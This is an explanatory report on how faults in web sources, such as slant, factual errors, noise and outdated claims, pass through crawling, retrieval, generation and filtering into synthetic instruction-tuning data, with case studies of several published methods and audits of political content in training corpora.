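# How Bias and Errors in Web Sources Pass into AI-Generated Training Data, and What Can Be Done

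## How web pages become training examples, and where faults can enter

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. When that dataset pairs instructions with suitable responses, the process is called instruction tuning, and it trains the model to answer questions rather than just continue text.

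People can write the pairs by hand, as they did for Databricks' Dolly-15k dataset, but this takes a lot of labour. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the exception. Increasingly, a language model writes some or all of the text, producing synthetic instruction data. Often the model turns the content of a web page or other source document into a question and an answer, which is called document-grounded synthesis. Pages can be slanted, wrong, cluttered or out of date, and these faults may pass into the training examples and then into the next model. Researchers have mostly studied this process one step at a time.

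### Why developers start from web pages

A model that generates training examples from memory tends to repeat itself, and it has no outside text to check its facts against. *CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Self-Instruct, a method that uses no source pages. Self-Instruct produced a biology question whose "correct" answer was that bacteria and their relatives lack a cell wall, though nearly all of them have one. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

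Making training examples from web pages has spread because it works. The pages are inexpensive and varied, and they contain facts that people have already written down. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned web documents into more than a billion instruction and answer pairs. Small models trained from scratch on such pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a test of mostly factual questions, compared with 24.0% for models trained on the same documents in the ordinary way. For fine-tuning, *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) describes a set of one million instructions based on web documents, and WebR, a method in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), needs hardly any human work.

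### One page on its way through

In an invented example, a retired pharmacist writes on a personal website in March 2012 that "theres still no good proof" that months of low-dose antibiotics stop children's urinary infections from "comming back". The post opens with "As of this spring" and ends with advice to ask a real doctor.

The pharmacist's claim was fair in 2012. A year earlier, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews all the studies on a medical question together, had concluded that large trials were still needed. Its 2019 update found that long-term antibiotics may reduce the risk of repeat infections, though the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against microbial resistance. The pharmacist's page stayed online after the update. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses the two reviews to show how a medical verdict changes.

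**Crawl.** A program follows links and saves the pages it finds. The best-known collection is Common Crawl, a free archive of web snapshots. Ziems and colleagues stress that it is not a random sample of the internet, because it grew from a list of starting addresses that volunteers supplied in 2008, favours wikis, news sites and blogs, and is heavily skewed towards English. If a 2023 snapshot includes the pharmacist's post, the snapshot's date shows when the post was captured, not when it was published, a distinction that *It's All About The Cards* (2021) makes about web archives.

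**Corpus.** Developers extract the text from the page's code, remove duplicates and discard obvious junk to produce a corpus, a large stored collection of texts. *RedPajama* (2024) lists C4, Dolma and FineWeb among the widely used corpora that began as Common Crawl data. The pharmacist's name and the line "Posted 14 March 2012", both in the page's margin, can easily be lost at this stage. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing pipelines do not keep the publication date. The web address often survives in a separate field, as *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes, but standard training documents do not include it. Provenance, the record of which source and processing steps produced an example, is therefore incomplete even before a model rewrites the text.

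**Retrieval.** A developer who wants medical questions needs medical pages. The usual tool converts every text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and then picks the pages closest to a query or a sample question. Closeness of this kind reflects subject and wording. Truth and date play no direct part in it, and the old post, full of the right terms, ranks well. (The same step serves retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a model answers a user with retrieved documents placed in its prompt. Here the output becomes training data instead.)

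In the generation step, a language model receives the page and an instruction to write a question and an answer. Ziegler and colleagues say this step strips noise and condenses the document to the essentials. From the 2012 post, the model might produce the question "Do long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children?" and the answer "There is no good evidence that they do." This training example omits the words "as of this spring", the misspellings and the advice to ask a doctor, each of which gave a careful reader of the post a reason to look further.

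Two experiments suggest that this loss occurs in practice. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts. It counted cases where a summary dropped a quantity such as "75% of patients", changed a past-tense result to the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The odds of such broadened conclusions were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts, and a prompt that demanded accuracy made them more likely. However, summaries from the Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

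The style of AI-generated text can also make false claims harder to recognise. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) asked ten people to judge news items. The participants recognised 40.7% of false items in the original human wording and 38.4% after ChatGPT had paraphrased them, a small difference. When the researchers told ChatGPT to make the text more convincing, in a serious, calm and informative style, the figure fell to 24.2%. Developers of training data ask for clear and informative answers, though not for deception, so their output may well be closer to the convincing version than to the plain paraphrase.

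**Filtering.** A second model, or a set of rules, then discards weak examples. Patel and colleagues used a judge model to grade each answer from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully addresses the question), and kept only answers graded 4 or above. In practice, this also removed answers that the source document didn't support. The outdated antibiotics answer would pass, because it is concise, on topic and consistent with its page. It may even pass a test of "factuality". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines the factuality of synthetic text as the share of its non-subjective sentences that the source document supports, and the outdated answer is factual by that measure.

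During fine-tuning, the new model is trained on this pair along with thousands of others. This makes it more likely to give the same answer, worded confidently as its own and without the year the information dates from. When the fault is a slant, researchers call its transfer to the new model "bias inheritance".

### Four faults that need separate cures

Bias here means a systematic slant for or against a group or viewpoint. A page can be biased through what it leaves out, even if every sentence is true. A factual error is a claim that was never true, and a source that makes many such claims, or fails to correct old ones, is unreliable. Noise is irrelevant or garbled material, such as menus, advertisements, or half a cookie notice in the middle of a paragraph. Age is a fault when a claim that was once reasonable no longer is.

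Developers have put most of their effort into removing noise. Rewriting a page does this well, but it keeps the page's claims, including false ones. Most leading models are also trained using quality filters, which are classifiers that score pages and drop the low scorers. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the benefit of these filters largely to the removal of bad text, though "bad" here does not mean false. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for newcomers, warns that the quality these filters measure does not correspond to truthfulness, and that they can favour writing typical of wealthier or more educated groups. Filtering out noise may therefore add bias. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the models trained on data most heavily filtered for abusive language produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it.

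Gan and colleagues compared what four well-known web corpora screen for. All four deal at least partly with harmful content. FineWeb and Nemotron-CC partly capture factual accuracy, while C4 and DCLM do not address it. None accounts for whether a text is time-sensitive. A date filter would check age but not accuracy, so it would remove old pages that are still correct along with outdated ones, and admit recent pages that are false.

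Filtering pages by date also requires knowing when each page was written. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that this date is often impossible to obtain, and instead uses the date the Internet Archive first indexed each URL. By that estimate, 92% of a large sample from C4 was written from 2011 to 2019, and some pages were written 10 to 20 years before collection.

Of 1,535 medical questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, Vladika and colleagues found that the verdict had changed for 512. They put these 512 to eight models, which gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Blind guessing among the three possible verdicts would give the outdated one about a third of the time. Their inspection of Dolma, an open training corpus, provides stronger evidence that a source's age matters. The titles of older reviews appeared in it more often than those of recent ones,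 presumably because they have had longer to spread.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about guidelines that have changed. The options include the current answer, the outdated one and two plausible wrong ones. When GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, made a mistake, it usually picked the outdated answer, which it did on 15% of questions. It picked the other two wrong answers on 3% combined.

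### Faults from the page and faults from the generating model

The pharmacist's claim came from the source, but a training example can also contain a fault that its page never had, because the generating model has biases and errors from its own training. The broadened conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are one example. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides another. The researchers gave 14 models an old medical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, much as a retriever might deliver an old page and a new one. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but carried it over fully in only 77.9%. It was fairly rare for the old advice to survive outright, at 5.9% in the small model that the researchers studied most closely. Many of the other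 failures were omissions, such as a missing condition on who should get the treatment.

Faults from the page and faults from the generating model call for opposite remedies. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may amplify the generating model's biases and errors, and they limit this by requiring at least 80% of each answer to be excerpts from the page. This leaves the model less room to add errors, but it also copies the page's own errors nearly word for word. A model with more freedom might correct the 2012 claim if it had learned the findings of the 2019 review. It might also replace correct information from a current page with outdated information, since Vladika and colleagues note that models sometimes use what they memorised instead of up-to-date text.

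Comparing a training example with its source page shows whether a plain factual error began on the page or with the model. Bias is harder to trace because it can come from which of the page's points the model kept. To find its source, researchers can change either the model or the page while keeping the other fixed.

### A simple calculation

The share of faulty pages in a corpus does not by itself give the share of faulty training examples, because each later step can favour faulty pages or weed them out. Odds make the steps easy to combine. If 5% of pages are faulty, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Then:

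*odds of a faulty example = odds of a faulty page in the corpus × the retriever's relative preference for faulty pages × their relative chance of passing the fault on and surviving the filter*

Each "relative" figure compares faulty pages with sound ones, so a value of 1 means that the step makes no difference.

In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 pages, 500 (5%) are faulty. The retriever selects 10% of the sound pages, which is 950, and 20% of the faulty ones, which is 100, so the faulty share rises to 100 out of 1,050, or 9.5%. Each selected page yields one training example, and each faulty page yields a faulty example. A filter then removes half of the faulty examples and none of the sound ones, which leaves 50 faulty examples out of 1,000. This only offsets the increase the retriever caused and returns the faulty share to 5%.

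A filter that discards half of the faulty examples and half of the sound ones would have left the share of faulty examples at 9.5%. The formula also omits faults that the generating model adds. If the model introduces faults into 2% of the examples from sound pages and the filter misses them, another 19 examples are faulty, and the share rises to 6.9%.

The starting share of outdated pages also has to be specific to the subject. A corpus may be 5% outdated overall but far more outdated on a medical question that researchers have recently reopened. If half the pages on children's urinary infections predate the 2019 review and repeat the older conclusion, the same retriever and filter will produce a dataset in which half the answers on that question are out of date.

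## What published methods do with their source pages

Researchers who publish a method for turning web pages into training examples usually describe the tests they use to discard bad pages and examples. Those tests show which faults they looked for, mostly problems with relevance, format or repetition.

Three recent methods have detailed published descriptions. CRAFT, from Ziegler and colleagues, builds a dataset for a single task, such as answering medical questions. WebR turns ordinary web pages into general-purpose instructions and answers. SYNTH, from 2026, takes almost all of its source material from Wikipedia. The developers did not compare a page's claims with an outside source at any point in building these datasets. Two older designs, instruction backtranslation and WebInstruct, help explain the newer ones, as does EQUAL, a technique for deciding which pages are worth processing.

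### Choosing pages by resemblance

CRAFT begins with a few examples, usually 32, that people put together by hand. Each contains a passage, an instruction and a good response. For the medical task, Ziegler and colleagues based the examples on public material from reputable health sites, including those of Britain's National Health Service and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

The program then searches a pool of 383 million documents for similar text. About 362 million of these, or 95%, come from C4, the filtered Common Crawl corpus. Wikipedia supplies 10.5 million, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange 9.5 million, and the how-to site WikiHow 190,000. A small model converts every document and every example into a list of 384 numbers, and the program ranks the documents by cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*:

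*similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)*

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. A score of 1, the closest possible match, means the lists point in the same direction. Half of the selected pages are the closest to one example, and the other half are the closest to the average of all the examples.

The formula does not take into account who published a page, so a passage from the National Health Service leads to any pages that resemble it. A supplement seller's article on blood pressure may score as well as a hospital's. Ziegler and colleagues want the example passages to match good web text in accuracy as well as in language and content, but choosing pages by this kind of similarity to an accurate passage is a poor way to ensure that they are accurate too.

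WebInstruct does choose between websites. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out to collect questions and answers already on the web, mainly in mathematics and science. They trained a simple classifier to tell 100,000 exam problems from 100,000 random pages, and ran it over Common Crawl. They grouped the results by website and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, pick from about 600,000 sites the ones that might contain instruction data. It picked around 50,000. After a second round of filtering, using GPT-4, 18 million documents remained.

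GPT-3.5 had to judge whether a site was likely to contain questions and answers, so a homework forum full of wrong answers would qualify. A credibility score would instead rate the site's record for accuracy.

Extracting questions from every page is expensive, and questions that have little to do with the intended task can make the trained model worse. EQUAL, which Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Documents Are What You Need for Extracting Instruction Tuning Data*, developed to deal with both problems, sorts the pages into about 1,000 clusters. It picks a cluster, has a model extract question-answer pairs from a few of its pages, and compares the pairs with a reference set, such as the training questions of a school mathematics test. It then repeats the process, each time picking the cluster with the highest score:

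*score = closeness to the reference set + α × √(2 ln N / n)*

Here *n* is the number of times the program has sampled the cluster, and *N* is the total number of samples so far. The second term gives rarely sampled clusters a bonus, so the program doesn't settle too soon on the clusters it favoured at first. As *N* grows, the weight α shrinks and closeness counts for more.

The technique saves a lot of work, because pairs from a small share of the pages can train a model about as well as pairs from all of them. Zhang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on pairs from 5% of the pages. The model scored 73.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 70.3% after training on pairs from all the pages. On the harder MATH test, it did worse with 5% of the pages than with all of them (35.1% against 40.0%), but slightly better with 20% (41.4%).

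In this scheme, a page is "high-quality" if its questions and answers resemble the reference set. Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme only on mathematics and programming. On a politically contested subject, it could add its own bias. If the reference questions mostly reflected one side's concerns, the program would search for more pages with similar questions.

### How a false claim gets through

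Published methods differ in how much of the source page's wording they keep. Instruction backtranslation keeps the most. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using the web document itself as the answer and having a language model write an instruction that the document might answer. Ziegler and colleagues see an advantage in this general approach because the model doesn't have to write the longer and more complex half of the pair. However, the answer may contain advertisements and irrelevant passages, and any false sentence on the page enters the training data unchanged.

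WebInstruct extracts question-and-answer pairs and discards the rest of the page. Only 30% of the 18 million documents contained such pairs, which gave about 5 million pairs. Two models then tidied the wording and, where an answer had no explanation, tried to add the reasoning that led to it. If the answer is wrong, this step asks the model to justify a mistake, and it may do so convincingly.

The model may also improve on the page. In one example from Yue and colleagues, a user of a homework site wrote that anything raised to the power of zero is 1, and the model's longer version added that the base must not be zero. One example doesn't show how often the models correct an answer or how often they add support for a wrong one.

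CRAFT replaces the page's wording altogether. Mistral 7B, a small open model, receives a retrieved page and three of the hand-made examples. For the question-answering tasks, it has to write one question with four options based on the text and give the correct answer. If the page makes a false claim, the model can easily mark that claim as correct. It could also list the true statement as one of the three wrong options, and a model trained on that question would learn to reject the truth.

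WebR uses a page in two ways, and either can carry a false claim into the training data. In two-thirds of its examples, a model reads the page and writes a request to rework it, perhaps as a short summary in plain language. The page and the request together form the instruction, which a model then carries out. The request usually concerns style, length or structure, so a faithful response repeats the page's claims, true or false. The damage may be limited, because the claim appears in a text that the new model is trained to rework, and the model may learn more about rewriting than about the subject.

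In the remaining third, the page helps to shape the answer to a question that stands on its own:

1. A model guesses what request the page would answer well.
2. It answers that request from memory, without the page.
3. It receives the page, the request and its own draft, and improves the draft.

In the last step, WebR prompts the model for an answer that is "of high quality and factually correct". This is the only mention of truth in WebR's instructions, but under the same prompt the model must base its improvements on the page, and it gets nothing else to check against. The step helps when the page is right and the draft is wrong. When the page is wrong, the model may follow it over what it learned in training and replace a correct statement with a false one. If the page and the draft contain the same error, nothing in the process would reveal it. Jiang and colleagues did not count how often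 each of these happens.

A model that had learned from the 2019 review might write a sound first draft, which the pharmacist's 2012 post would then contradict. Unless the model takes the post's age into account, it has no obvious reason to keep its own version.

Two features of WebR that add variety could also add bias. For about half of its examples, WebR has the model focus on a specific part of the page, which can separate a claim from its date or from a warning further down. WebR also has a model guess the profile of the page's author in up to 30 words, and the instruction it writes must "strictly follow" that profile. A landlord association's page might lead to the request "Explain why rent limits hurt tenants", which takes the author's conclusion for granted. The profiles helped only slightly. Without them, WebR's average fell from 28.41 to 28.31 on three instruction-following tests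 and from 52.43 to 52.02 on four tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

### What the filters throw away

CRAFT's appendices list every reason for discarding an example, with the number of cases. For its largest medical dataset, the program retrieved 60,000 pages and ended up with 50,001 usable examples, of which the researchers needed 25,000. The reasons for the losses were:

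| Reason | Number discarded |
|---|---:|
| Too similar to another generated example | 5,221 |
| Wrong format | 2,911 |
| Too long | 890 |
| Exact duplicate | 773 |
| Too similar to a hand-made example | 204 |
| **Total** | **9,999** |

These account for all the missing examples, so CRAFT rejected none for being false, outdated or slanted. WebR's filter is narrower still and removes instructions that are nearly identical to others. Jiang and colleagues list the lack of more advanced data selection as a limitation of the method.

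Ziegler and colleagues did read a range of finished examples, checking factual accuracy among other things. They present two biology questions from CRAFT as correct and well formed. One asks which simple organism formed the first stromatolites, layered rocks built up by microbes, "approximately 2 billion years ago", but geologists date the oldest widely accepted stromatolites to about 3.5 billion years ago. The wrong date could have come from the source page or from Mistral 7B. It does not affect the expected answer, cyanobacteria, and the question meets every formal requirement. The error got past both the filters and a human reader who examined the example for publication.

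### What the test scores measure

The methods do produce better models. After training on 25,000 CRAFT examples, Mistral 7B answered 48.0% of a set of medical entrance exam questions correctly, compared with 39.1% after training on the 32 hand-made examples alone. Its score rose from 65.7% to 80.4% in biology and from 55.3% to 62.1% on common-sense questions. *MAmmoTH2* reports a larger gain in mathematics, where training on WebInstruct raised the same model's GSM8K score from 36% to 68.4%.

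Medical professionals wrote the exam questions, so CRAFT's gain suggests that the retrieved pages helped on the whole. But the gain is an average over the topics in the exam. A model can gain nine percentage points and still learn false claims, especially about subjects that the exam doesn't cover.

Ziegler and colleagues also compared their trained models with the version of Mistral 7B that wrote the training examples. The trained models did as well or better on every task except recipes. The researchers take this as evidence that the gains came from the web pages rather than from the writing model's own knowledge. If they are right, errors in the pages can pass into the new model in the same way as facts.

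The clearest evidence on rewriting comes from Jiang and colleagues, who ran several methods on the same web pages. About 70% of the pages came from Common Crawl's English text, 15% from a collection of mathematical pages and 15% from the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers used Llama 3 70B to produce 100,000 examples with each method, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set. The table gives the average scores on instruction-following tests. DoG-Instruct is another method that builds instructions around existing documents.

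| Training data | Average score |
|---|---:|
| WebR | 28.17 |
| DoG-Instruct | 20.84 |
| Instruction backtranslation | 13.65 |
| WebInstruct | 10.00 |
| No fine-tuning | 7.31 |

All the methods started from the same pages, with the same false claims and slants, so WebR's lead must come from how it processed the text. It produced clean, fluent answers from messy pages, while backtranslation used the messy text itself as answers. WebInstruct was at a further disadvantage because it looks for ready-made questions and answers, which most web pages do not contain.

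The average combines five figures from four tests. In three of them, a version of GPT-4 judges the answers. In the fourth, a program checks whether the answers follow precise instructions, such as a word limit. GPT-4 may mark down an obvious error, but none of the tests traces claims back to the source pages or checks for bias. A dataset that preserved every false claim in good prose might have scored just as well. The comparison is strong evidence that rewriting reduces noise, but it doesn't show how rewriting affects falsehood and bias.

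The results on factual knowledge are less impressive. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 8B scored 60.56% before fine-tuning and 60.85% after training on the same WebR data. The score dropped to 52.68% when Jiang and colleagues used a version, written by GPT-4o-mini, in which every page served as material for an answer and none as part of an instruction. The reason is unclear. False information in the data could have lowered the score, but fine-tuning can also change how well a model answers multiple-choice questions.

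The choice of pages seems to affect what the model learns. When Jiang and colleagues added medical pages to an equal mix of general, mathematical and programming pages, the model's score on a medical exam rose from 46.83% to 49.98%.

The paper's ethics statement makes claims that the paper's measurements don't cover. It describes the datasets as "reported to be safe and free of content that may contain discrimination", and also as free of personal information. The measurements cover the variety, quality, difficulty and length of the examples, but include no count of discriminatory statements or personal details, and no comparison of how the examples treat different groups. The researchers also restricted the models to reconstructing web content, which they expect to reduce the risk of harmful output. This may keep a model from inventing harmful material, but it offers little protection when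 the source page already contains such material.

### When the good pages run out

More data did not improve CRAFT's results on one of its five tasks, writing recipes. A model trained on 25,000 examples did worse than one trained on the 32 hand-made examples, though it still did better than a model trained on recipes from an established dataset.

To find out why, Ziegler and colleagues measured the quality of the training data. They sampled instructions from datasets of different sizes and had Llama 3 8B write new answers to them. A larger model then chose between the new answer and the one in the dataset. The dataset's answer was chosen about 40% of the time for the sets of 100 and 500 examples, but only about 30% of the time for the set of 25,000.

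The researchers think the main reason is that the program runs out of suitable pages. It takes the closest matches first, so a bigger dataset has to include weaker matches. One of these pages seems to have been about stocking a kitchen, and became an instruction to "prepare a dish using items from your well-stocked pantry, freezer, and fridge". Another apparently listed several salads, which the model merged into a single recipe that began with greens and ended with a scoop of ice cream.

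The format check rejected far more recipes than medical questions, 18,684 of 60,000 compared with 2,911. The ice-cream salad passed because the example had an instruction, a list of ingredients and a series of steps.

Irrelevant pages probably don't fully explain the decline. Ziegler and colleagues saw a similar decline in datasets from Self-Instruct and from Evol-Instruct, which makes existing examples more complex. Neither method retrieves pages, so some of the decline may come from generating ever more examples of the same kind.

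The researchers suggest a rule for when to stop adding examples, or more quality checks. A stopping rule would help with off-topic pages, but it would do less about a false medical page, which can rank near the top and produce an answer that a judge model scores highly.

### Starting from a trusted source

SYNTH's developers avoided most of the selection problem by starting from a small collection they trust. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several European universities, describes this dataset, which is based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 are on Wikipedia's list of "vital articles", its volunteers' guide to the most important topics. The developers added articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps, and several thousand pages from Wikipedia's sister site Wikibooks, mostly on cooking and other practical subjects.

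Two specially trained models then expand this material. The first reads a passage and writes questions about it, varying the difficulty, the language and the kind of person asking. The second writes a chain of reasoning and an answer, using the original passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. One question in five calls for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that models trained on the data don't learn to answer everything with confidence. The process turns about 80 million tokens, or word fragments, of source text into almost 80 billion. The developers trained models from scratch on this data, without a separate fine-tuning stage.

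The researchers tested what the models had learned by asking them about the subjects of 500 of the source articles. Another model split each answer into single claims and compared them with the article. Of the claims that the article supported or contradicted, 79.3% were correct for a SYNTH model with about 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on more than 200 times as much text. The largest SYNTH model got 81.7% right, slightly below the 82.6% for OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar amount of computation per word. But a larger share of all the SYNTH model's claims had support in the article.

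It is hard to say how much of this success comes from trusting Wikipedia. The researchers trained another model of the same size on the plain text of English Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on conversations and exam questions. It scored 10.2% on a set of open-ended tests, while the SYNTH model scored 24.3%. Both had a trusted source, so much of the difference must come from converting the text into questions and answers. The researchers did not test the same conversion on ordinary web pages, which would show how much the better source adds.

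The test also treats the Wikipedia article as the truth, so it gives a model credit for repeating the article's errors. Such an error could spread widely in the training data, because the method expands every passage about a hundredfold. If Wikipedia's editors later correct the article, the dataset keeps the old version until someone rebuilds it.

The narrow base also limits which subjects the models can answer questions about. The researchers tested them on the subjects of 600 well-regarded Wikipedia articles that were not among the sources. The largest SYNTH model declined to answer for 66.8% of these subjects, compared with 19.8% of those it had trained on. Declining is sensible when a model lacks the information, but when it did answer, only 61.7% of its claims were correct, compared with 81.8% for subjects it had trained on. OLMoE declined only 7.2% of the time, and 81.1% of its claims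 were correct, presumably because it had trained on web pages that covered many of these subjects.

The choice of articles also introduces bias. *It's All Training* acknowledges that the selection favours knowledge relevant to English-speaking Wikipedia contributors. About a fifth of SYNTH is in other languages, but English sources shaped that part too, so a question in French may reflect an English-speaking editor's idea of what matters. For the 40,000 less central articles on the vital list, the method uses only the introduction. If a regional exception or a minority view appears only in a later section, the training data will not include it.

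An automatic rating system rated SYNTH highly for safety and integrity, about level with plain Wikipedia text. Such ratings can identify offensive or corrupted documents, but a safe article can still tell a country's history from an outsider's point of view.

A trusted collection makes more sense when the subject has an agreed authority. The developers also fine-tuned a SYNTH model on material made from telecommunications standards and related Wikipedia articles, and its score on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. The official document settles most questions about a technical standard, but few political or historical subjects have such a source.

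### The checks side by side

The table lists the checks in each method's published description. For instruction backtranslation, it follows the account by Jiang and colleagues, and for WebInstruct, it covers how the dataset was built. Rewriting can also be used to repair source pages, with explicit instructions to remove errors or bias, but none of these methods uses it mainly for that purpose.

| Method | Source | Selection rule | Rewriting | Checks on truth | Checks on bias |
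|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, Ziegler and colleagues | C4 (about 95% of the pool), Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, WikiHow | Similarity to a few hand-made examples | Mistral 7B writes a new instruction and response | No filter; researchers read some finished examples | None; the C4 subset excludes sexual and other unsafe content |
| Instruction backtranslation, as Jiang and colleagues describe it | Web documents | Not specified | A model writes the instruction; the document is the answer | None described | None described |
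| WebInstruct, Yue and colleagues | Common Crawl | Resemblance to exam problems; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pick promising sites | Models extract pairs, tidy them and add missing reasoning | No separate step | No separate step |
| WebR, Jiang and colleagues | 70% Common Crawl, 15% mathematics, 15% code | Fixed shares of each source | The page becomes part of the instruction or helps to improve the answer | One prompt asks for a factually correct answer, with only the page to check against | An ethics statement, without a measurement |
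| EQUAL, Zhang and colleagues | Mathematical web pages and Stack Overflow, a programming site | Clusters whose pairs resemble a reference set | A model extracts and tidies pairs | No separate step; the trained models take mathematics and programming tests | None described |
| SYNTH, *It's All Training* | 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some Wikibooks pages | Wikipedia's list of vital articles, plus additions | Models write questions, reasoning and answers | Comparison of the trained models' claims with Wikipedia articles | Automatic ratings for safety and integrity; no test of viewpoint |

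## Audits of source corpora and instruction datasets

The published methods rarely check a page for truth or slant, so their output depends heavily on what their source corpora contain. Auditors study a corpus by classifying a sample of its documents. In several recent audits, researchers looked for political slant, and other researchers have tried to date the text.

### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

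In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) counted politically slanted documents in the training data of open models. They extended the audit to newer data in 2026, and it now covers six datasets. Four are for pre-training: RefinedWeb (filtered Common Crawl pages), the Pile (an older mix of web pages and other text), and Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, which the Allen Institute for AI used for its open model OLMo 3. The other two are OLMo 3's fine-tuning set and its preference set, which pairs better and worse answers to the same request.

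Dolma 3 alone is four terabytes, far too much to classify in full, so the researchers used reservoir sampling, which reads through a dataset once and keeps a fixed number of documents, swapping them at random so that every document has the same chance of ending up in the sample. They drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the others, and used the whole preference set. They left out collections of code and mathematics and removed documents that weren't in English, so the percentages describe only the English prose in the datasets.

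Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral, with instructions to consider partisan wording, policy positions, and what the document emphasised or left out. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the researchers kept the left or right label. If one chose left and the other chose right, they used Gemma's label. "Neutral" covers both political text with no clear leaning and text with no politics in it, but the researchers found that most neutral documents were casual conversation, programming, arithmetic and similar material.

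| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning set | Fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference set | After fine-tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

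Politically engaged text makes up 5.4% of pre-training documents on average, but 2.46% of post-training documents. The fine-tuning set has 41% fewer left-leaning documents per thousand than the pre-training corpus Dolma 3, and 83% fewer right-leaning ones. The fine-tuning set of the previous model, OLMo 2, was even more one-sided, with 2,863 left-leaning documents and 242 right-leaning ones in the sample.

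As with outdated pages, the overall figure hides differences between subjects. In the RefinedWeb sample, documents in favour of more environmental protection outnumbered those against it by almost four to one. On migration the two sides were nearly even, with 234 documents for tighter restrictions and 280 against. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, CRAFT's main source, and found strong progressive leanings on subjects such as gender equality and abortion rights, but a fairly even spread on economic ones. A developer who retrieves pages about abortion law may therefore get a much more slanted collection than one who retrieves pages about taxes.

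### How far to trust the counts

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,923 American news articles labelled by people. It correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it probably undercounts left-leaning text. Correcting for this alone would raise Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25. The classifier did better on 145 slanted documents from the Dolma corpus, correctly identifying 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones.

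Neutral documents wrongly labelled as political are harder to correct for. The classifier gave a political label to about 14% of the neutral news articles. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, because it labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political, but neutral pages are so common that even a low rate matters. If it mislabelled 2% of them, those mistakes would make up nearly a third of the documents it marked as political. The 145 Dolma documents included no neutral ones, so they can't be used to estimate this error rate. The published margin of error for Dolma 3, from 1.73 to 1.82, covers sampling error but not the classifier's mistakes.

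The labels also follow American politics. The prompt defines left-leaning text as biased towards "Democratic/progressive viewpoints" and lists "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although that is the tax's legal name. A European page that takes public healthcare for granted might count as left-leaning for that reason alone. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) studied models' answers on American and Chinese issues in two languages, and they call for measurements specific to each language and context.

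As a second check, Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied about 85% of the matched documents in Dolma 3 and 86% in RefinedWeb. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so these shares would be high even if a corpus drew equally on all of them.

Classifying websites instead of texts can give different results. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, to study the Common Crawl corpus FineWeb. They attribute 24.8% of the text in its 2025 release to the hyperpartisan right and 22.4% to the hyperpartisan left. In a second count, based on which party's voters shared a site on Twitter, the two together make up only 31.0%. Such counts cover everything a site publishes, including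 recipes and football results, so they can't show whether a given page is slanted.

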